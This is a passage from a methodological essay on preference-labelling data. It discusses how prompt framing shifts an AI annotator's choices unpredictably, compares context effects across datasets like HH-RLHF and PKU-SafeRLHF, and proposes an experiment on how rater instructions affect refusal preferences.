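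Even deliberate framing has unpredictable effects. To make the lower price look small, Mohammadi put the word "only" before it in 1,024 equivalent versions of the flight question. Muse Glimmer became more likely to choose the cheaper flight in 347 versions and less likely in 429, with no change in the other 248. A researcher who tried one version could have reported an effect in either direction. An exchange rate from an AI annotator is similarly known to hold only for that model with that prompt until the researcher has tried others, which is much cheaper with a language model than with people.

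### Separating context from the mix of pairs

The most useful comparisons hold the options fixed, because the mix of pairs then can't explain a difference:

| Comparison | Same options? | Likely source of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and matching | Yes | Context |
| One language model, different wordings | Yes | Context, though the rate itself may not have changed |
| Overall and component labels in PKU-SafeRLHF | Largely | Context, since the questions differ |
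| UltraFeedback's labels and a safety scorer | Yes | Context, since the two apply different criteria |
| Clinicians who choose an answer that is no safer | No | Mostly the mix of pairs, since most cases are ties |
| Medical specialties | No | Cannot be told apart |
| Refusals in HH-RLHF and LMArena | No | Cannot be told apart |

Researchers could resolve the last case by taking conflict pairs from both HH-RLHF and LMArena and having one group of raters score them all. They would also randomly assign new annotators one of two instructions: choose the response you would want as the user, or choose the better response with safety in mind. If the rate changed with the instruction in both datasets, context would be the main cause. If it differed between datasets under both instructions, the requests and responses would matter more. Detecting a doubling of the rate would take about 1,500 labels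 for each combination of dataset and instruction, or 6,000 in all, a small number for a preference dataset.
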